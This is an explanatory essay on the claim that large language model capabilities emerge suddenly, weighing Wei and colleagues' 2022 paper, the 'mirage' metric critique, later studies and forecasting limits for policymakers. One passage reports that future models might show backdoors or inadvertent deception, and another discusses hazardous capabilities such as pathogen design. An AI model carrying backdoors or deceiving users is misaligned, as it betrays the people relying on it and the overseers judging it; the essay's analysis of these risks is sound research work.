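# Should policymakers be told that AI capabilities emerge suddenly? The evidence and the "mirage" critique

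## What "capabilities emerge suddenly" claims, and why policymakers were told it

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models have. The term caught on in 2022, when a group of researchers, many of them at Google, collected dozens of examples. By the following spring, campaigners for a pause in AI development had used it in an appeal to laboratories and governments. Lay audiences usually hear the term as "AI capabilities emerge suddenly". That statement combines several claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

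### Scale, loss and scores

A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Programmers don't write in the grammar or the facts; the model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

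Loss is a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts text. It falls as training compute grows, roughly following a power law, L = aC⁻ᵇ, where L is loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to existing models. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Relations like this are called scaling laws. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how they moved model-building from trial and error towards engineering, where a company can predict what its money will buy.

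Spending more on training lowers a model's loss, but a policymaker wants to know whether the model can write working code or find a security flaw. To measure such abilities, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Exact match, for instance, gives full marks for the right answer and nothing for any other. Many of the tests in this debate also use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few worked examples before the question and the model continues the text without any further training.

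### The 2022 paper

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the scores in their examples stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. The scale axis is logarithmic, so a rise that looks sudden may span a tenfold increase in compute.

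Arithmetic is the most familiar case. One benchmark mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then their scores rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). These thresholds are a factor of five apart, which makes it hard to name a single scale at which arithmetic appears. Ganguli and colleagues report accuracies for three-digit addition alone: under 1% for GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore date the ability to a model that got over 90% of these sums wrong. Most of the rise came between the last two sizes, a thirteenfold increase, with no GPT-3 model in between to show how gradual it was.

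The other case, Word in Context, is more instructive for forecasting. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on the one-shot version (with a single worked example), even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then scored above chance without that change at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (540 billion parameters), while a smaller PaLM with about a tenth of the compute had scored far lower. GPT-3's developers knew the system well and had seen it fail, but they still misjudged what more scale would do.

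Wei and colleagues were more careful than many who later cited them. They warned that exact-match scoring can make steady small gains look like a jump, because it gives no credit for a long answer that is mostly right. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks. They also measured loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it was improving in small models whose scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict where scores would jump.

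They also expected emergence thresholds to change. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A method for teaching models to follow instructions at first worked only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A regulator who writes an emergence threshold into a rule should expect it to go out of date, probably because smaller models will show the same ability.

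Wei and colleagues discuss danger only briefly. They write that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, and that future models might show backdoors, inadvertent deception or the synthesis of harmful content. Their evidence on social harms was mixed. Scaling had so far improved results on one test of gender bias about occupations, but another study found that bias can grow with scale when the context is ambiguous. The jumps they tabulate are in harmless skills such as addition and fact checking. A briefing should present the step from these skills to hazardous capabilities as an inference by analogy, though it may be a reasonable one.

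### Four claims in one sentence

"Capabilities emerge suddenly" can mean any of the following:

1. Performance rises sharply with scale.
2. Nobody could have forecast the rise.
3. Nobody trained the model for the ability.
4. Nobody noticed the ability until someone tested for it.

Researchers mix these claims too. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four uses of "emergent properties" in the literature. One use refers to a property that a model has without explicit training for it, while another refers to the opposite, a property that it learned from its training data. Their four uses do not exactly match the list above, which sorts the claims by the evidence each would need.

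Wei and colleagues' one-line definition of emergence does not mention a sharp rise, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer for policymakers. CSET adds that Wei and colleagues clearly did not mean to include gradual gains. They adapted their general notion of emergence from Steinhardt's 2022 blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which used "emergence" for a qualitative change that comes from more scale and "phase transition" for the cases where the change is sharp. Showing that a change is sharp requires models at closely spaced sizes and a metric that does not itself produce the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 "mirage" critique focused on the metric.

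Whether a capability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be forecast. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, while a slow improvement may still surprise people who had no method for projecting it. Wei and colleagues ruled out only simple extrapolation from smaller models' scores, which leaves open whether a better method could give a prediction, with a stated error, before the developer trains or tests the model. Ganguli and colleagues compare the difficulty to predicting weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average; performance on one task can likewise jump while the average over many tasks changes smoothly.

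The basic training task for a language model is to predict text, so nearly all of its abilities are, in a weak sense, ones nobody trained for. Such abilities need not appear suddenly. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, without training specific to it, but Wei and colleagues declined to call the result emergent because the scores had risen along a smooth, predictable curve. Rogers and Luccioni raise a stronger objection, which is that an ability nobody trained for may still have come from the training text. ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, but the web is full of chess transcripts. To show that an ability did not come from the training text, someone would have to search that text for anything resembling the task, and companies seldom disclose it. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence for emergence in this stronger sense.

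The last claim, that abilities go unnoticed, is the easiest of the four to defend. It can be true even if abilities improve gradually and training is well understood, and it doesn't depend on the choice of metric. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had adapted for the game, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. People also discover techniques after training that bring out more of a model's abilities. CSET gives the example of asking a model to work step by step, which can greatly improve its mathematics without changing the model. Wei's 2023 reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, also says that one reason to care about emergence is that nobody has tested every possible task.

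### Sharp in scale, fast in time

Emergence graphs plot performance against compute, not time, but a minister who hears "suddenly" will think of weeks. The jump on the Word in Context benchmark came between GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in 2022, so it took about two years. The arithmetic jump came between two models that OpenAI described in the same paper, so outside readers saw both results at once. How quickly capabilities improve over time depends on how quickly developers increase compute. If they increase it fast enough, even a capability that improves smoothly with compute can advance faster than a legislature can respond.

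Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, estimated that new capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. The estimate rests on only a few examples. But it concerns calendar time, so the worry that institutions will respond too slowly would remain even if every capability turned out to improve smoothly with scale.

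### An older meaning of "emergence"

Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergence" first, and they mean something different by it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain that a property is emergent when it permits a new and simpler description of a system, one that leaves out the small-scale detail and still predicts what the system will do. In fluid dynamics, their example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. A property can be emergent in this sense without appearing suddenly. By their standard, a jump in a benchmark score is not evidence of emergence unless someone also finds a matching change in the network's internal organisation.

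CSET describes a looser form of the older usage, in which a system's behaviour is emergent if it is hard to work out from the system's parts. By this definition, every ability of a neural network is emergent, including ordinary ones, because developers specify a learning procedure and then find out what it has produced.

A lay listener cannot tell which sense of "emergent" a speaker intends. The claim "These models have emergent capabilities" is close to a truism in CSET's looser sense, unproven in the sense Krakauer and colleagues use, and disputed in the sense Wei and colleagues use. Terms borrowed from physics add to the confusion. Wei and colleagues call the change a phase transition, and *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, credits them with making that comparison rigorous. Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison. They note that temperature is a single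 quantity, whereas "scale" stands for an enormous body of text and billions of interacting parameters, and that it isn't clear language models have distinct phases.

### From research papers to an open letter

The policy argument is older than the 2022 paper. In the 2021 essay, Steinhardt warned that a risky capability such as hacking might appear too quickly for anyone to respond, and called for early work on such risks. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote explicitly for policymakers. They argued that predictable loss draws investment into ever larger models, while unpredictable abilities make the consequences hard to anticipate. They also argued that harmful abilities absent from small models might appear in large ones. Wei and colleagues cited both papers in their passage on risk.

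The phrase reached a mass audience on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its 31,810 signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The letter does not define "emergent" or cite Wei and colleagues. "Unpredictable" points to the claim about forecasting, but a reader could take the phrase in any of the four ways. The case for a pause also rested on concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of human control, so disproving sudden jumps in capability would not refute the whole case.

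Around the same time, US Senator Chris Murphy repeated a garbled version of the claim about training, writing on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and that nobody had programmed it to. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the complexity paper, replied that every sentence was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), Mitchell explained that the training data held plenty of text about chemistry and that no agent inside the chatbot decides to learn anything. Murphy answered that the wording was shorthand and accused the critics of bullying policymakers away from regulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told VentureBeat that such talk distracted from existing harms, including automated systems that audit Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones. Murphy could have made the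 defensible point that developers do not fully know what their models can do, but he overstated how the ability arose.

Official wording has since become more careful. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which an international group of experts wrote for governments, distinguishes overall performance, which developers can partly predict from scale, from specific capabilities. According to the report, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably predict, far in advance, if and when a specific capability will appear. This is the forecasting claim alone, and it does not depend on whether capabilities rise sharply.

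## What the mirage paper shows, and what it does not

The best-known challenge to sudden emergence is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by three Stanford computer scientists (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). They use "emergent" more narrowly than Wei and colleagues do in their one-line definition, to mean a change in a model's outputs on a specific task that is both sharp and unpredictable as models grow. They argue that many of the reported jumps come from the metric. They propose that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, and that an all-or-nothing metric makes this improvement look like a sudden jump.

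### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 0.69 means the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and a loss of 0.05 means 0.95. Since p = exp(−loss), p rises smoothly if loss falls smoothly as models grow.

Now take an answer that is L tokens long (L stands for length from here on), and a metric that gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model passes with probability pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The two scoring rules give very different pictures of the same model:

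| Chance p of one right token | Pass rate, L = 5 | Wrong tokens, L = 5 | Pass rate, L = 20 | Wrong tokens, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | about 0% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.2 |

On the 20-token task, a model that improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8 goes from an average of ten mistakes per answer to four, but its pass rate rises only from about zero to 1%. Removing three more mistakes adds 35 percentage points. Someone who saw only the pass rate would conclude that the ability appeared late and suddenly. Because pᴸ = exp(−L × loss), a 20-token answer needs a quarter of the per-token loss of a five-token answer to reach the same pass rate, so pass rates on long tasks stay near zero for longer as models improve.

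The formula assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote is false. They defend the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones. They also treat every token as equally hard, and they acknowledge that one step in their appendix is a very rough approximation. When a model adds numbers, one missed carry can spoil several digits at once. If mistakes cluster like this, more answers come out entirely right than pᴸ implies, and exact match distorts the trend in performance less. In the extreme case, where the tokens are all right or all wrong together, the pass rate is p, and a jump in the score would reflect a jump in the model's per-token accuracy.

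The starting premise is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Scaling laws describe average loss over a large body of text, but the derivation depends on the loss on the answer tokens of one task. If pᴸ holds, GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition means that the per-token loss on those sums fell by a factor of about eleven, whatever the value of L. Loss on text in general falls far less between the same two models. Scaling laws therefore do not imply that p rises smoothly on a given task, so p has to be measured.

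Small tests can also make a weak ability look absent on a graph. If a model's true pass rate is 0.1% and the test has 100 questions, the model will score zero about nine times in ten. On 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. An answer is usually marked correct if the model gives the right option its highest probability. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from wrong to right. The Brier score instead measures the squared difference between that probability and 1, which falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. This at least partly answers the doubt that Wei and colleagues had raised about jumps on classification tasks. But a benchmark score averages many questions, and this doesn't explain why many of them would become correct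 at about the same scale, as a sharp jump in the average requires.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the usual jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the model's answer. The scores now improved steadily instead of jumping, a difference that came from the scoring rule.

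"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used a larger set of test problems. On this larger test, every model scored above chance even on exact match, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the sums. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ implies.

The analysis is limited by the number of models. OpenAI offered outside users only four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Four are enough to show that the models were improving before exact match registered it, but too few to show what happens across the 26-fold gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where most of the rise in arithmetic scores took place.

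The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collaborative benchmark of more than 200 tasks. Most of the other models were private, so they worked largely from published scores. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an "emergence score", which is high when the total change in performance is large compared with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. (Stanford HAI's press article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), gives 29 metrics, which does not match the paper.) Wei's hand-annotated list contained emergent abilities under only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

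The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the benchmark's tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever caused the jumps. The rescoring of LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench, is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

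The mirage paper also warns that anyone who searches BIG-Bench for jumps will probably find some that are due to chance, because there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families to search. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million. Its own figures multiply to 88,000, but that is still enough for the warning to hold.

For the last test, they tried to produce jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they invented a metric that counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed low and then rose sharply as the networks grew. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving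 credit only when a network got every image in a set right. In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda described this as an interventional experiment, in which they changed one variable and showed that it caused the effect. The experiment proves that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but finding out whether one produced a particular jump in a language model requires rescoring that model's outputs.

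### What the authors concede

Schaeffer and colleagues write that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that emergent abilities are impossible in large language models. They argue that some of the reported abilities appear to be products of the analysis. Their preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They softened this in the published version to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", which is the wording to cite.

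The mirage paper also allows that its explanation could be true alongside a rival one, in which the power law itself has breaks and some abilities really do appear abruptly. The researchers could not query several of the models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM and Chinchilla, which leaves out PaLM's jump on Word in Context.

Finally, the mirage paper concedes that the best metric depends on what people want from a model, and it reports no known study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds. If users treat anything short of a correct answer as worthless, an all-or-nothing score tracks usefulness better than edit distance does.

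These results weaken one of the four claims that "capabilities emerge suddenly" can contain, that performance rises sharply with scale. They partly weaken the claim that nobody could have forecast the rise, because they give a forecaster something to extrapolate while the headline score is still zero. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smooth curves predictable, but they did not test this by forecasting one, for instance by predicting the largest GPT-3 model's score from those of the smaller models. Their experiments do not address whether anyone trained the models for these abilities. They lend some support to the claim that abilities go unnoticed until someone tests for them, since longer tests showed that small GPT-3 models could occasionally do sums they had seemed unable to do on shorter tests.

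### Wei's reply

Wei's 2023 reply to critics starts with the purpose of a metric. A user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and no principled way to decide how much. Miranda disagrees in the AIhub interview, noting that a school exam still gives marks to a pupil who forgets to carry a one. Edit distance is an odd way to award partial credit, however, because if the right answer is 378, it scores 379 and 978 the same, since each has one wrong digit.

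Both can be right, because the metrics serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic needs the exact-match score, but a forecaster can use any measure that helps predict the next model's exact-match score, even if it would be an arbitrary way to grade answers.

Wei accepts this second use if the smooth measure predicts the score people care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth measure did. In principle, a forecaster could estimate p for the next model and calculate pᴸ, but in practice small errors in p grow. For a 20-token answer, an estimate of 0.95 that could be off by 0.02 either way gives a pass rate anywhere between 23% and 54%. The forecaster also has to know L, which is easy for a sum but hard for breaking into a computer network. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*,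 Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are in that sense still unpredictable.

The reply also includes cases where changing the metric does not remove the jump. On one BIG-Bench task, which asks for text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei shows performance rising sharply at the same threshold under several metrics that give partial credit.

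The partial-credit evidence is the weaker of the two, because a metric can give partial credit and still be sharp. Schaeffer and colleagues show this for BLEU, a metric that compares runs of words in the answer with runs in a reference text. In its usual form, BLEU gives zero to an answer that shares no four-word run with the reference, however many of its words are right. The kink in the loss is much harder for them to explain, because their derivation assumes that the loss falls smoothly. Wei also mentions tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes and then rises steeply. Exact match cannot turn steady improvement into a decline, because pᴸ rises whenever p does.

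Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still showed jumps under continuous metrics and in one-step predictions. A later review of research on the inner workings of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that metric choice explains some of the reported cases but not others.

### Were the smooth metrics chosen after the fact?

Matthew Barnett (2023) shared the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk. Some commenters thought the smooth metrics were a product of hindsight. They argued that researchers had picked accuracy before anyone knew how it would behave with scale, while the critics had looked for a measure that would straighten a curve they had already seen. Somebody can always find such a measure, they said, if there are enough to choose from. They asked what anyone had used the smooth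 metrics to predict in advance.

Defenders replied that partial credit is a natural idea, and that all-or-nothing marking may be common only because it is easy. As a fair test, they proposed keeping the same two metrics and checking whether progress on new benchmarks stays smooth.

The charge that the metrics were tailored does not fit the Brier score, which was introduced in 1950 to check weather forecasts and was already in BIG-Bench. It fits token edit distance a little better, since Schaeffer and colleagues adapted that measure from an older one for their own purpose. The complaint about missing predictions was fair, because policymakers who want warning need an actual forecast, and a curve straightened afterwards shows only that a forecast might have been possible.

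### Capabilities that matter only when complete

Computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those requiring a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the rest. Barak adds that people may not know how to split such a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. A developer could then forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

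This also applies to dangerous capabilities, as came up in the LessWrong discussion. A model may be harmless when it can do 90% of the work of designing a pathogen, but dangerous once it can do all of it. An all-or-nothing score is appropriate for this kind of hazard, and a jump in that score reflects a real jump in danger, even if the model improved smoothly at each part of the task.

The mirage paper still gives evaluators a practical reason to score each step of a task when the steps are known. If the tokens in the table above stand for steps, a model at p = 0.8 finishes a 20-step task 1% of the time but gets 16 of the 20 steps right on average. Counting only finished attempts would hide most of that progress.

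An incomplete capability can still be harmful. A person with some expertise might supply the missing steps. If failure has few consequences and success is easy to recognise, an attacker can also keep trying. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

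## Whether jumps survive smooth metrics, and whether they can be forecast

Smooth metrics removed many of the reported jumps, but Wei's example of a kink in the loss suggested that some would remain. Several groups have since tested this by training their own models, which lets them choose the model sizes, repeat the runs and record any scores they want. They found that some jumps did survive. Forecasting has proved harder still, because even a smoothly rising curve can give a badly wrong prediction.

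### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted performance against loss instead of model size. Size had become a poor guide to performance. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to law, and used less training compute. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of the same design on the same text, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

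On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were two exams (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and two sets of math word problems. On these, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

To test the mirage explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with smooth metrics. The probability that models gave to the right option showed the same threshold. So did the Brier score, although it had also been improving before the threshold. They argue that this earlier improvement need not reflect better performance, and arithmetic supports them. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all four options. A model that knows none of the answers averages 1.5 if it is always certain of a random guess, but a better 0.75 if it gives every option 25%.

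These results show that a threshold can survive a change of metric, but "jump" overstates what happened there. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually as loss fell, so only the slope changed abruptly. Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems, so the mirage explanation may still hold for those. The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokens, so nobody can use it as a warning level for another developer's models.

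The flat stretch still makes the improvement hard to forecast. Someone who had only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen MMLU scores of about 25%, and no rise in the probability of the right option from which to predict the improvement.

A good MMLU score takes both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on this exam to the format. If they are right, a model could learn a good deal of history and law before it learns to reply with the letter of an option, and an evaluator who relied on multiple-choice questions would miss that knowledge.

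### The same model trained many times

Most scaling graphs show a single training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A graph drawn from one seed could show steady improvement while a graph from another showed a sudden jump.

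The researchers then replaced exact match with a smooth metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model either had or had not learned the general method, and that the chance of learning it changed gradually with size. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose fairly smoothly, even where the most common score jumped. No run succeeded below a certain size, but that size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

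This may also explain why larger models do worse before they do better on some of the tasks Wei had cited against the mirage account. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs did not get worse.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a setup closer to a real language model. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final layers to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero, worse than guessing, because they failed to give a valid answer. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The larger model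 reliably did so at 10%.

Because results vary by chance between training runs, a developer that trains one model at each size sees only one of the possible results for that size. If a third of runs at some size would succeed, a single failure is weak evidence about the next model. A sensible forecast would include both the probability that a run succeeds and its expected score if it does.

### From small experiments to frontier models

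A change in training data can also produce a jump, as Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary text and tested whether models could recall the facts. Accuracy stayed near zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60%. They saw a similar jump when they kept the size fixed and increased the share of biographies, and saw it again in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Longer training barely helped when the share was low.

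Since these curves show accuracy, they do not by themselves answer the mirage critique. They do suggest that a developer could cause a jump by changing the data, without making the model larger. One possible reason is that skills compete for limited capacity in small models, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, so rare facts might not be learned until they become common enough.

Smooth average loss does not rule out sudden learning either. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model on three-digit addition and broke its loss down by example and by the direction in which the parameters were moving. They found sharp drops at different times for different groups of examples, including one that corresponded to carrying a digit. Many such drops can add up to a smooth curve. But these drops occurred during the training of one model,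 so they do not show whether capabilities jump between models of different sizes.

Experiments like these show that smooth metrics do not always remove jumps, but they do not show how often frontier models behave this way. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times, and an invented task isolates one skill, whereas real work combines many. Du and colleagues came closest to realistic conditions, with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and they found a change of slope. In the seed experiments, larger models reliably learned what smaller ones learned only by luck. If that holds at the frontier, the least predictable skills will be those the newest models can only just learn, which are also the ones a policymaker is most likely to ask about.

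In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) likewise conclude that smooth metrics flatten some jumps but not others. They add that for most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue, nobody has yet tested whether a corresponding mechanism formed inside the network.

### From a smooth curve to a forecast

Even when per-step accuracy improves smoothly, small errors in forecasting it compound over a long task. If a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right 90% of the time but the true figure is 95%, they will predict a 12% success rate on a 20-step task when the actual rate is 36%.

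Accuracy on single-token answers is hard to forecast for a different reason. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who co-wrote the mirage paper, worked with other colleagues on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which covers five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in the calculation that turns loss into accuracy weakened the relationship with scale, and they traced this to the probabilities the models gave the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 30% is marked right if the other three get 24%, 23% and 23%, but wrong if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options, which the smooth curve for the right answer does not show.

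The survey by Berti and colleagues lists several methods that try to forecast better. PassUntil has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, so testers can measure a success rate of one in ten thousand instead of recording zero. Other methods forecast loss from compute and then the score from loss, or use a related task that starts to improve earlier. All of them assume that a relationship seen in weaker models will hold in stronger ones. In Du and colleagues' exam results, a line drawn through the weaker models' scores would have failed to predict the stronger models' scores. According to the survey, the link between loss and performance can also break down completely when a task is unlike the training data.

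### Progress that does not come from scale

The 2022 claim was about scale, but developers now have other ways to improve a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Better algorithms get more from the same compute, and better prompting can raise scores without any training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

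Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss at that stage does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with an index of general capability beside the loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
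|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected o1 to be about as capable as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 to be the best of the four. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss perform equally well, but they studied models that had only been pretrained, all on the same text, and their finding does not extend to models like these.

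### A steady trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress without reference to scale. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

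The method favours a smooth result. The horizon summarises a model's passes and failures across all the tasks, so sudden gains on single tasks tend to average out. The result also depends on the choice of units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

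The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those completion times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

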